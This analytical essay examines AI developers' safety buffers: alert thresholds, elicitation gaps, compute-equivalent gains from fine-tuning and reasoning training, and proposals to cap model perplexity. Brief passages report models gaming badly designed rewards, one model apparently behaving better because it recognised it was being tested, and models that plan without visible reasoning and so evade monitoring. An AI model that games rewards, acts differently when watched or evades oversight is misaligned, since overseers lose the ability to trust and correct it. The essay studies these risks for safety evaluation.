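The main addition in version 3.1 is a set of Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a company post updated that April, that the TCLs are meant to help DeepMind spot less extreme risks sooner. A TCL is itself a danger level with its own safeguards, whereas an alert threshold only warns that a danger level may be near. DeepMind set TCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and for the risk that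 a model could evade basic oversight. It set none for cyberattacks, where its models had triggered alerts most consistently.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page still listed version 3.1 as the latest in July 2026. The company assessed its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, against both CCLs and TCLs that October.

### Which Gemini models reached an alert threshold

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, the CCL for helping attackers. Deep Think also reached the alert threshold for CBRN threats. DeepMind could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN CCL itself, but ruled it out after further analysis. The next results came out that November in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

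| Area | Gemini 3 Pro's results | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but 0 of 13 simulated full attacks | Reached |
| CBRN threats | Accurate answers, but rarely new or complete enough to help an attacker significantly | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Persuaded people more than printed arguments did, but no more than Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reached |
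| AI research | About double the Gemini 2.5 scores on two tasks, with a total far below the threshold | Not reached |

The hard cyber challenges each test one skill that an attacker would need, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12. DeepMind expected these challenges to become too easy, so it worked with an outside partner on a harder set that simulates complete, multi-stage attacks. Because Gemini 3 Pro couldn't finish any of those, DeepMind concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but below the CCL. It released the model with safeguards against misuse, including query filters, training to refuse harmful requests and ongoing attempts by red teams to break through them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next model, also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by the outside archive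 ConductAtlas.

DeepMind was right to prepare the harder set before the old one saturated. But the two sets together give little information about how much room was left, because the model solved 11 of the 12 challenges in the old set and none of the 13 in the harder one. If those 13 were a random sample of such attacks, a model able to solve 20% of such attacks would still score zero about one time in eighteen. Partial scores, such as the number of stages completed, would show much more clearly whether the next model was getting closer to solving the harder challenges.

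DeepMind also improved its testing methods between generations. Gemini 3 Pro had more steps per attempt than earlier models, as well as a web search tool, a tool for reading long files and, on Windows, a Python tool. It had 75 attempts at each challenge, compared with 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 10 to 30 for the Gemini 2.0 models. A single success counted as a solution, so more attempts gave a model a better chance of solving each challenge. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 10% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts, 53% in 75 and 63% in 100. An alert threshold of, say, eight solved challenges would therefore represent a different level of ability each time the number of attempts changed.

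DeepMind acknowledges that results from different generations are not strictly comparable. It preferred to measure the newest model accurately, because older models are further from the danger levels. That is sensible for deciding whether to release a model, but to size the buffer for the next one, DeepMind needs to know how much of the rise from 6 to 11 came from a better model and how much from better tools. It could find out by rerunning Gemini 2.5 Pro with the new tools. If most of the rise came from the tools, the earlier tests had a large elicitation gap, and the buffer has to allow for one. If most of it came from the model, the buffer has to cover fast growth in capability between generations instead.

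The CBRN results come closest to a published case of a moved threshold. Deep Think reached the alert threshold in August 2025. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it in November, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on one biology benchmark, particularly on DNA cloning questions, and about as well on a virology troubleshooting test. DeepMind had changed its framework between those dates. Under version 2.0, the CCL covered models that could significantly help a poorly resourced actor with scientific protocols, making the actor substantially more able to cause mass casualties. DeepMind now asks whether the model's help would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale" in specific scenarios. It considers the new version better calibrated to real-world harm.

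That may well be true, since a model can know a lot of biology without helping an amateur much in a laboratory. However, DeepMind gives no figure for the alert threshold before or after the change, and doesn't report whether Deep Think would have reached the new one. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the threshold moved or how much the models differed. DeepMind limited the practical consequences by keeping its CBRN safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

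DeepMind also relied partly on evidence from the previous generation of models. It considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices doing laboratory work with AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. Such a trial measures real-world help much more directly than an exam, but it is slow, and by the time the results arrived DeepMind was about to release a newer model. Applying the results to Gemini 3 Pro assumes that it wouldn't help novices much more than the older model did.

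### Do the warning signs come early enough?

An alert threshold only works if a measurable precursor ability appears early enough before the dangerous one for the developer to test the model, notice the precursor and respond. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart criticise the way developers rely on assumptions like this. They want regulators to make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and to halt development if the developers can't. They argue that many of these assumptions, including that elicitation is adequate, cannot currently be well justified.

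For cyberattacks, DeepMind's results support the first half of the assumption. Gemini 3 Pro mastered most of the individual skills before it could carry out a whole attack. The second half is less certain, because models may become able to carry out whole attacks soon after they master the skills. DeepMind describes an attack in its harder set as having four successive stages: reconnaissance, exploiting a flaw, mapping the network, and exploiting a second flaw. If a model succeeds at each stage 60% of the time, and the stages are independent, it completes the attack 13% of the time (0.6⁴). At 90% per stage, it completes the attack 66% of the time, so a model that is 1.5 times as reliable at each stage is about five times as reliable at the whole attack.

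Real agents can retry a failed stage, and some failures will affect several stages at once, so the actual curve may look different. But the calculation shows why the gap between a precursor and a dangerous ability can be large at first and then disappear within one generation of models. A developer that measured the gap while models were weak would overestimate how much time it had.

New models also arrive quickly. Google DeepMind's published results for the Gemini 4 family show that by 30 November 2026 a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had scored 54.8% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym. Gemini 4 Argon, whose safety report dates from October, had scored 42.0%. The alert threshold is based on different tests, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another. On CWE-bench, another cybersecurity benchmark, Carbon led Argon by only 71% to 68%. Still, at this pace, three months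 of fine-tuning progress, the interval DeepMind chose in 2024, would be a long time between tests.

### How a growing gap delays the alert

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a theoretical model to describe two ways testing can fail. Estimates of how dangerous AI systems are can become biased, and developers can notice too late that a system has crossed a threshold. The paper attributes both problems to uncertainty about how capabilities develop and to competition between developers.

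A simpler calculation with invented figures shows how the bias causes the delay. Suppose a model's true ability starts at 40 points and grows by 2 points a month. The CCL is at 70 points, so the model reaches it in month 15. The test initially misses 4 points of ability, which puts the first score at 36. The developer sets the alert threshold at a score of 54 and tests every six months.

If the elicitation gap stays at 4 points, the score rises as fast as the ability. If the gap instead grows by 0.75 points a month, because newer models benefit more from tools and computation that the test doesn't provide, the score rises by only 1.25 points a month.

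| Month | True ability | Score if the gap stays at 4 | Score if the gap grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| 6 | 52 | 48 | 43.5 |
| 12 | 64 | 60 (alert) | 51 |
| 15 | 70 (CCL reached) | no test | no test |
| 18 | 76 | 72 | 58.5 (alert) |

With a constant gap, the developer gets the alert three months before the model reaches the CCL. With a growing gap, it gets the alert three months afterwards. The general rule is

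**months until the score reaches the threshold = (alert threshold − first score) ÷ (monthly growth in ability − monthly growth in the gap).**

This gives 18 ÷ 2 = 9 months in the first case and 18 ÷ 1.25 = 14.4 months in the second. The developer then has to wait for the next scheduled test. If the gap grew as fast as the ability, the score would never rise, so the alert would never trigger.

DeepMind can respond to an inadequate buffer by testing more often or by adjusting the threshold, and adjusting the threshold works better in the example. If the developer tested every three months, it would get the alert in month 15, just as the model reached the CCL. More frequent tests shorten the wait for the next test but repeat the same underestimate. Lowering the alert threshold to 50 would bring the alert back to month 12, even with tests every six months. But to know that 50 is the right figure,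 the developer has to measure how fast the gap is growing by repeating its elicitation experiments on each new generation.

A developer can also keep the gap from growing by improving the test, as DeepMind did when it gave Gemini 3 Pro more tools and steps. This is particularly important because AISI found that newer models gain more from large inference budgets. In version 3.1, DeepMind added inference computation to what it tries to supply in its tests, but it doesn't specify how much.

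The checks between full assessments are less reassuring. After a post-training run, DeepMind looks at the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores to decide whether it needs to test for dangerous abilities again, and it may run a lighter version of those tests. If users build a much better scaffold after release, no training run prompts a check, so DeepMind would have to learn of the improvement from outside evaluators or by monitoring how people use the model.

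### How much elicitation is enough

Shah and colleagues leave open how much effort a developer should put into eliciting a model's capabilities. They doubt that a developer must outdo every attacker, which is reasonable because thousands of people may work on a released model for months. But a developer that tests less thoroughly needs a wider buffer between the alert threshold and the critical capability level (CCL). If DeepMind tests less thoroughly than attackers would and sets the alert only slightly below the CCL, attackers could reach the CCL with a model that never triggered the alert.

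The company recognises part of this. In versions 3.0 and 3.1 it writes that others may put significantly more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than DeepMind puts into assessing the risk, so tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect any other group to try much harder than DeepMind to use its models for this. It may therefore judge how close a model is to the danger level by how much AI is speeding up its own work. Version 3.0 allows it to base the alert threshold on such evidence instead of test scores.

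This avoids much of the elicitation problem, since thousands of engineers using a model every day will discover abilities that a short test misses. But the evidence may arrive late, because a model reaches the lower of the two CCLs for AI research only when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially accelerated as a result. To get a warning before then, DeepMind would have to set the alert at a much smaller acceleration, which it might struggle to distinguish from the effects of more chips or a good idea.

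Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. Partial automation is a precursor one would expect to see before the whole process speeds up.

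## Post-training gains measured in units of training compute

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both stated their sixfold buffers in effective compute. To judge whether the buffer was large enough, they had to know how much extra training compute would give the same improvement as a better scaffold or a round of fine-tuning. Three months after Anthropic set its buffer, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to estimate this across many techniques, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed ways of improving a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Most improved performance on some test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have.

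### The compute-equivalent gain

Tests of AI models use different scales, so ten extra points on a mathematics test may represent more or less progress than ten extra points on a knowledge test. Davidson and colleagues chose training compute as a common unit because models trained with more of it tend to do better at most tasks. They define the compute-equivalent gain of a technique in four steps:

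1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute C, and measure its performance p without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 1 means the technique did not improve the model, and a result of 5 means the improved model performs like an unimproved one trained with five times the compute.

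Step 3 is the expensive step because it requires training a series of larger and larger models. Davidson and colleagues instead searched published results for cases where a small model with the technique outperformed a larger model without it. Since the larger model fell short of p*, its training compute is a lower bound for C′.

Toolformer is one such case. Its creators took a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. The original model had taken about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train. GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters and none of these tools, had taken about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer did better than GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so on those tests

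**C′ ÷ C > (3.1 × 10²³) ÷ (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.**

The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 0.1% of the original training.

On other tasks the same model gained less. In question answering it beat OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model with about seven times its training compute, so its gain was more than 7. In translation it showed no significant improvement, even though it had access to a translator. The compute-equivalent gain of a single technique therefore ranged from 1 to more than 20, depending on the test.

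Even the figure of 20 is uncertain, because the method assumes efficient training. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, and researchers later found that smaller models trained on much more text perform as well with less compute. An efficient C′ could be well below the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, so the true gain could be below 20.

### How much the techniques added

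The survey covers tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. For a selection of these, the table shows the one-time compute for fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute, and how much more computation each answer takes.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | None in translation, over 20 in mathematics | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
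| Looking up similar text in a database | Almost none on two datasets, about 43 on another | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1x |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | About 2 on two tests, over 26 on another | None | 5x to 50x |
| Chain of thought (reasoning in writing before answering) | About 9 on two mathematics tests, over 67 on a letter puzzle | None | Up to 10x |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible steps | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80x |
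| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 in mathematics | About 0.05% | 200x |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned to follow instructions | None on many language tests, over 3,900 at following instructions | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

The figure for InstructGPT doesn't mean that fine-tuning made the model thousands of times more capable. A compute-equivalent gain depends on how much the technique helps and on how little extra pretraining would have helped. Suppose each doubling of training compute adds s points to a test score, and a technique adds g points. The gain is then

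**C′ ÷ C = 2^(g/s).**

If a post-training technique adds 10 points to a model's score and doubling training compute adds 5, the technique is equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute. If each doubling adds only 1 point, the same 10 points are equivalent to a 1,024-fold increase. Pretraining on ordinary text is a slow way to teach a model to follow instructions, so even a modest amount of suitable fine-tuning is equivalent to an enormous increase in training compute.

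Most of the techniques are cheap. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, and in some cases less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Fine-tuning at 0.1% of that cost would take $50,000, which many more people could afford than could afford to train such a model.

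Anthropic's 1% allowance for post-training would have covered up to $500,000 of spending on a $50 million model. Most of the surveyed techniques fit under that limit, including the one whose gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by over 3,900. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text would exceed it, because it costs about 10% as much as the original training. The high running costs are a weaker obstacle than they seem, since an attacker may need only one good answer.

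### The gains against a sixfold buffer

Let D again be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, so that Anthropic's tests trigger at D/6. A compute-equivalent gain of 20 would then make the model perform like one at 20 × D/6, or 3.3 D. A gain of 5 would take it to 0.83 D, just inside the buffer. In the worst case, however, Anthropic's fourfold test interval left a factor of only 1.5 between the model and D. Every technique in the table has a gain above 1.5 on at least one test.

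This comparison exaggerates the problem for careful testers. A buffer only has to cover techniques that the tests leave out and those that other people invent before the next test. If the testers let the model reason in writing and give it a good scaffold, the score already includes those gains. The larger figures apply to tests that omitted written reasoning, as some of Anthropic's did in 2024.

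The gains also depend on the task being tested. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic but does little for its ability to plan a cyberattack, whereas a larger training run usually improves both. The survey's figures come mainly from tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and language. To find out how much fine-tuning could improve a model's ability to make a pathogen, a developer would have to measure the gain on biological tasks.

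For many agents, there is no meaningful figure. Davidson and colleagues describe scaffolds that let a model play Minecraft or run chemical experiments with laboratory equipment. A bare model can't do these things, so there is no amount of extra pretraining to enter as C′. This is a serious gap for safety margins, because a scaffold that makes a new kind of task possible may be more dangerous than one that raises the score on a task the model could already do.

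The gain from combining techniques is also hard to predict. Two techniques worth 5x and 6x would together be worth 30x if they worked independently, but might be worth barely more than 6x if both mainly prevented the same arithmetic mistakes. In one example from the survey, fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text gave a gain of about 5x on science and engineering tests and over 67x on mathematics tests. When the researchers also had the model answer each question many times and submitted the most common answer, the gains rose to over 6x and over 2,000x. Most of these figures are lower bounds, so the ratios between them are rough, but this voting seems to have added little in science and engineering and a great deal in mathematics.

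Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate, although they consider the estimates informative as a group. For example, their estimate of a gain of about 400 for LATS on a question-answering test came from a trend fitted to only two data points. METR later measured such gains directly on agents built from GPT-4.

The survey is therefore poor evidence for any particular buffer, such as 20x or 100x. But it shows that inexpensive techniques could use up a sixfold buffer on some tasks, so a developer who relied on that buffer needed evidence that its own tests had already captured most of the gains.

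### A gain that grows with the model

The survey also reports that some gains grow with model size, so a developer can't measure them once and apply the result to later models. Chain-of-thought prompting usually improves performance more in larger models. Larger models can also learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, which help small models little.

Suppose that each doubling of training compute adds 3 points to a test score. Written reasoning adds 2 points to an old model's score and 12 points to a new one's. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern that the survey describes. The formula gives:

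| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Points added by written reasoning | 2 | 12 |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.6 | 2^(12/3) = 16 |
| What is left of a sixfold buffer | 6 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 3.8 | 6 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.4 |

A result below 1 means that the gain is larger than the buffer. If the developer had measured a gain of 1.6 on the old model and assumed it was constant, it would have underestimated the new model's gain by a factor of ten. A small model may be unable to complete a chain of reasoning without a mistake, so prompting it to reason helps very little. The same prompt helps much more once a model can do so.

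The gain can also shrink. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain of thought when they repeated their estimate with more recent models, but they also used different tests, so it isn't clear whether the models or the tests caused the drop. A newer model might reason step by step without a prompt. The prompt would then add little, because the baseline score would already reflect that ability, and a margin that allowed for the old gain would count it twice.

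Better training algorithms may depend on scale as well. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) discusses how AI might accelerate its own development and considers whether much algorithmic progress comes from methods that only emerge at new scales of training. If so, experiments on small models would give developers little warning of the gains from these methods.

### Forecasting gains that nobody has made yet

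Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer deciding whether to release a model should consider how much future post-training techniques might improve it. They propose a safety buffer to cover these gains, so the developer has to forecast them.

In compute-equivalent terms, the buffer has to be at least

**growth in effective compute before the next test × gain that the test missed × gain from techniques invented in the meantime.**

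Suppose a developer tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every six months, whichever comes first. If its tests miss a gain of 2, and new techniques add a factor of 3 each year, or a factor of about 1.7 every six months, the buffer has to be 4 × 2 × 1.7, or about 14. If the developer publishes the weights instead, it no longer trains that model, so the factor of 4 becomes 1. But outsiders may keep improving the model for years. Over two years, new techniques would add a factor of 9, and the buffer would have to be 2 × 9 = 18.

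Uncertainty in the forecast makes the difference between the two situations much larger. If new techniques might add anything from 2x to 10x a year, the secure model needs a buffer of between 11 and 25, while the published model needs one of between 8 and 200. A rough forecast for the next six months can therefore be useful, but one for the lifetime of published weights may be almost useless to the developer.

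There was good reason in 2023 to expect further gains. Researchers had already combined techniques and improved on earlier ones such as chain of thought. Davidson and colleagues predicted that this would continue, but couldn't say how much the techniques might add in total or how the gains would change as models grew. Forecasters also had little data for estimating a trend on dangerous tasks, rather than ordinary benchmarks.

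### What reasoning training added

Reasoning models tested such forecasts within a year. Earlier techniques mostly involved prompting a model to reason or selecting its best answer, whereas reinforcement learning let developers train it to reason well.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. It notes that the faster progress on the index roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Timing alone can't establish the cause, and April 2024 was five months before OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model.

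Epoch AI also combines the index with data on training compute to estimate how much progress came from larger training runs and how much from better software. The software share includes both reasoning training and better pretraining methods, so it doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain for reasoning alone.

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running collection of comments, that the 2024 acceleration appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Progress in Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar factor, about two, in late 2025. Many people attributed this later acceleration to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suggests that the cause may have been large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic began later than OpenAI. Under either explanation, a six-month buffer based on the old trend would have lasted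 only about three months after the change, and nothing in Anthropic's own record up to mid-2025 would have shown that the change was coming.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that help separate the contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, as measured by perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

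Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a model. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The test records the probability q that it gave to the token that actually came next. Over a text of n tokens,

**log-perplexity = −(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log qₙ) ÷ n,**

and perplexity is the exponential of that number. If a model gives the three tokens of a very short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-perplexity is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A lower number means better prediction. Developers also call log-perplexity "loss", because it is the quantity that pretraining reduces.

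On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a wider proposal based on this measure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI developers to agree on limits to how capable their systems may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggest perplexity as the shared measure and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

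Perplexity has advantages over test scores as the unit for a margin. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, it saturates more slowly than an ordinary benchmark, and it doesn't depend on scaffolds or prompts, so testers don't have to worry about elicitation. Unlike a count of operations, it also reflects improvements in training methods. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. California and New York use that number as a threshold in their laws on frontier models.

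A limit would still need a number, and Altman and Brockman did not propose one. They wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a short summary of their essay, gives some reference points. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These observations were made after the fact. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

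The pace of change makes it hard to set a margin in this unit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A buffer of 0.022 that a developer set in 2025 to last a year would have lasted about seven weeks at the new rate.

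Timing may explain part of the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the old trend was too slow to serve as a guide, and the new one may be too fast. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admitted using only a small amount of test data. The data came from OpenAI's own codebase, so other developers can't simply compare their figures with OpenAI's.

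### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Four days after Altman and Brockman's proposal, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and released Anthropic's own, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important drawback for safety margins is that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning.

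The perplexity test gives a model no chance to reason. If a text contains "17 × 23 = 391", the test records the probability that the pretrained model assigns to "391" immediately after the equals sign. A reasoning model can first work out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51, then add them to get 391. Reinforcement learning may have made it much better at this, but the test measures the model as it was before that training.

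OpenAI's models show how large the omission can be. 机器之心 gives their log-perplexity alongside their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are ordinary models, while o1 and o3 are reasoning models. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Looking at the whole curve, Mowshowitz credits post-training and reasoning models with almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, because by this measure its pretraining barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

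The same figures give a rough estimate of how much training compute reasoning training was worth. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, mainly through better pretraining. Suppose its effective training compute was k times GPT-4o's, and that each further point on the index requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15.5 and 22 points more than GPT-4o, so their compute-equivalent gains were about k^1.55 and k^2.2.

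| Assumed k | Gain for o1 | Gain for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 5 | 12 | 34 |
| 10 | 35 | 160 |

The value of k is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. The gain estimated for reasoning training also includes the effects of every other improvement OpenAI made after pretraining, and of the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer. Still, o1's gain would have fit inside a sixfold buffer only if k was below about 3.2, and o3's only if k was below about 2.3. Reasoning training alone would therefore likely have used up the buffer that Anthropic and Google DeepMind once chose.

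Between June 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic released three versions of Claude Sonnet, numbered 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. All three had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but their scores on the index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. Anthropic's old testing schedule required tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which the company had proposed in 2023 to track partly through how well a model predicts unseen text. By that measure, effective compute did not grow over those eight months, so it would not have triggered the tests. Only the schedule's other rule, which required tests at fixed intervals of time, would have caught the improvement.

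Adding the compute spent on reinforcement learning to the total would not solve this. Suppose a developer spends 100 units on pretraining and 50 on reinforcement learning. Total training compute rises by a factor of 1.5, even if the second stage improves the model as much as a twentyfold increase in pretraining would have. When fine-tuning used less than 1% of training compute, a developer could leave it out of the total and make a separate allowance for it. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share, the total includes more of the compute used in post-training but still does not measure how much post-training improved the model.

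机器之心 reports METR's finding that by 2026 pretraining loss had begun to fall several times faster, but the capability index had not sped up by a similar amount. A developer that used loss to estimate growth in ability would have set its safety margin too small in 2024 and perhaps too large in 2026.

Perplexity can also rank two pretrained models in the wrong order. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate model doesn't always have the lower perplexity, because the measure penalises misplaced confidence. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.7 has a perplexity of 1.8. A model that is right 80% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.5. A limit that stops models with a perplexity below 2 would therefore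 stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one.

Developers subject to a limit could exploit such weaknesses. Kaplan points out that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how it ends a training run or by adding a second training objective. The commercial cost is low because customers don't pay for low perplexity. By contrast, a developer could look worse on an index of finished models only by selling a worse product or misreporting its results.

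Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal. He offers preliminary evidence from the misalignment scores of four recent Claude models, where lower is better. The scores fall steadily as pretraining gets stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was in a test, which may be why it behaved better.

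There is still a good argument for a limit on perplexity. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this, though he expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. If the main danger is a model that can plan without writing out its reasoning, the strength of its pretraining may be the right thing to limit, and it matters less that perplexity doesn't measure what a model can do with visible reasoning. This argument doesn't apply to the margins for cyberattacks or biological weapons, because an attacker benefits from a model's help whether or not the model's reasoning is visible.

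Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is accelerating AI research. He also supports having companies wait some days before using a new internal model for research, so that evaluators have time to test it. An index of finished models would have registered the gains of o1 and o3. But such an index also brings back the elicitation gap, because the score depends on the tools and inference budget the testers provide. In the comparison Kaplan published, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one.

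## METR's agent experiments and its one-hour bound

In March 2024 METR measured how much post-training and better scaffolds improved one model, OpenAI's GPT-4. METR ran every agent on the same tasks, whereas Davidson and colleagues had compiled their compute-equivalent gains from other people's results. It published the results with an evaluation protocol, which included a score for autonomous ability and a rule that a model scoring below one hour was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

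### Post-training against scaffolding

METR collected 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, faulty servers to repair, rough numerical estimates and hard science questions that the agent could research online. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the weighted score, while hacking made up 2% and machine learning 1%. Agents could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and their scores had levelled off by that limit.

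The first three agents shared a basic scaffold with a short prompt and two tools, one for system commands and one for Python code. Only the model changed, from the raw pretrained GPT-4 to the version OpenAI first released and then to its June 2023 update. METR kept the June version for the rest of the experiment and improved the scaffold in three stages. METR first adopted OpenAI's chat format, then added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and images. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best.

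| Agent | Tasks solved (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-4, basic scaffold | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training, basic scaffold | 30 ± 6% |
| The same model, METR's best scaffold | 38 ± 6% |

OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own improvements added only 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to dramatically improve a model that a developer has already competently fine-tuned to act as an agent, but it still expected substantial room for improvement.

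For a safety margin, the upper end of the estimate matters more than the middle. If the errors in the last two scores were independent, the gain from better scaffolding would be 8 ± 8.5 points, which is compatible with anything from no gain to a gain of about 16 points. The real range may be narrower, because both agents attempted the same tasks.

METR gave reasons why its figures might be too high. It chose tasks whose difficulty would separate these particular agents, and it dropped some task families in which a GPT-4 Turbo agent never succeeded. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so a better prompt might have narrowed the 25-point gap.

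The figures might also be too low. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, which offered a limited form of training, and METR did not try obvious techniques such as fine-tuning on human demonstrations. The tasks were also not particularly dangerous, and METR thought there might be more easy improvements to find on dangerous tasks because OpenAI had probably done less to optimise its models for them.

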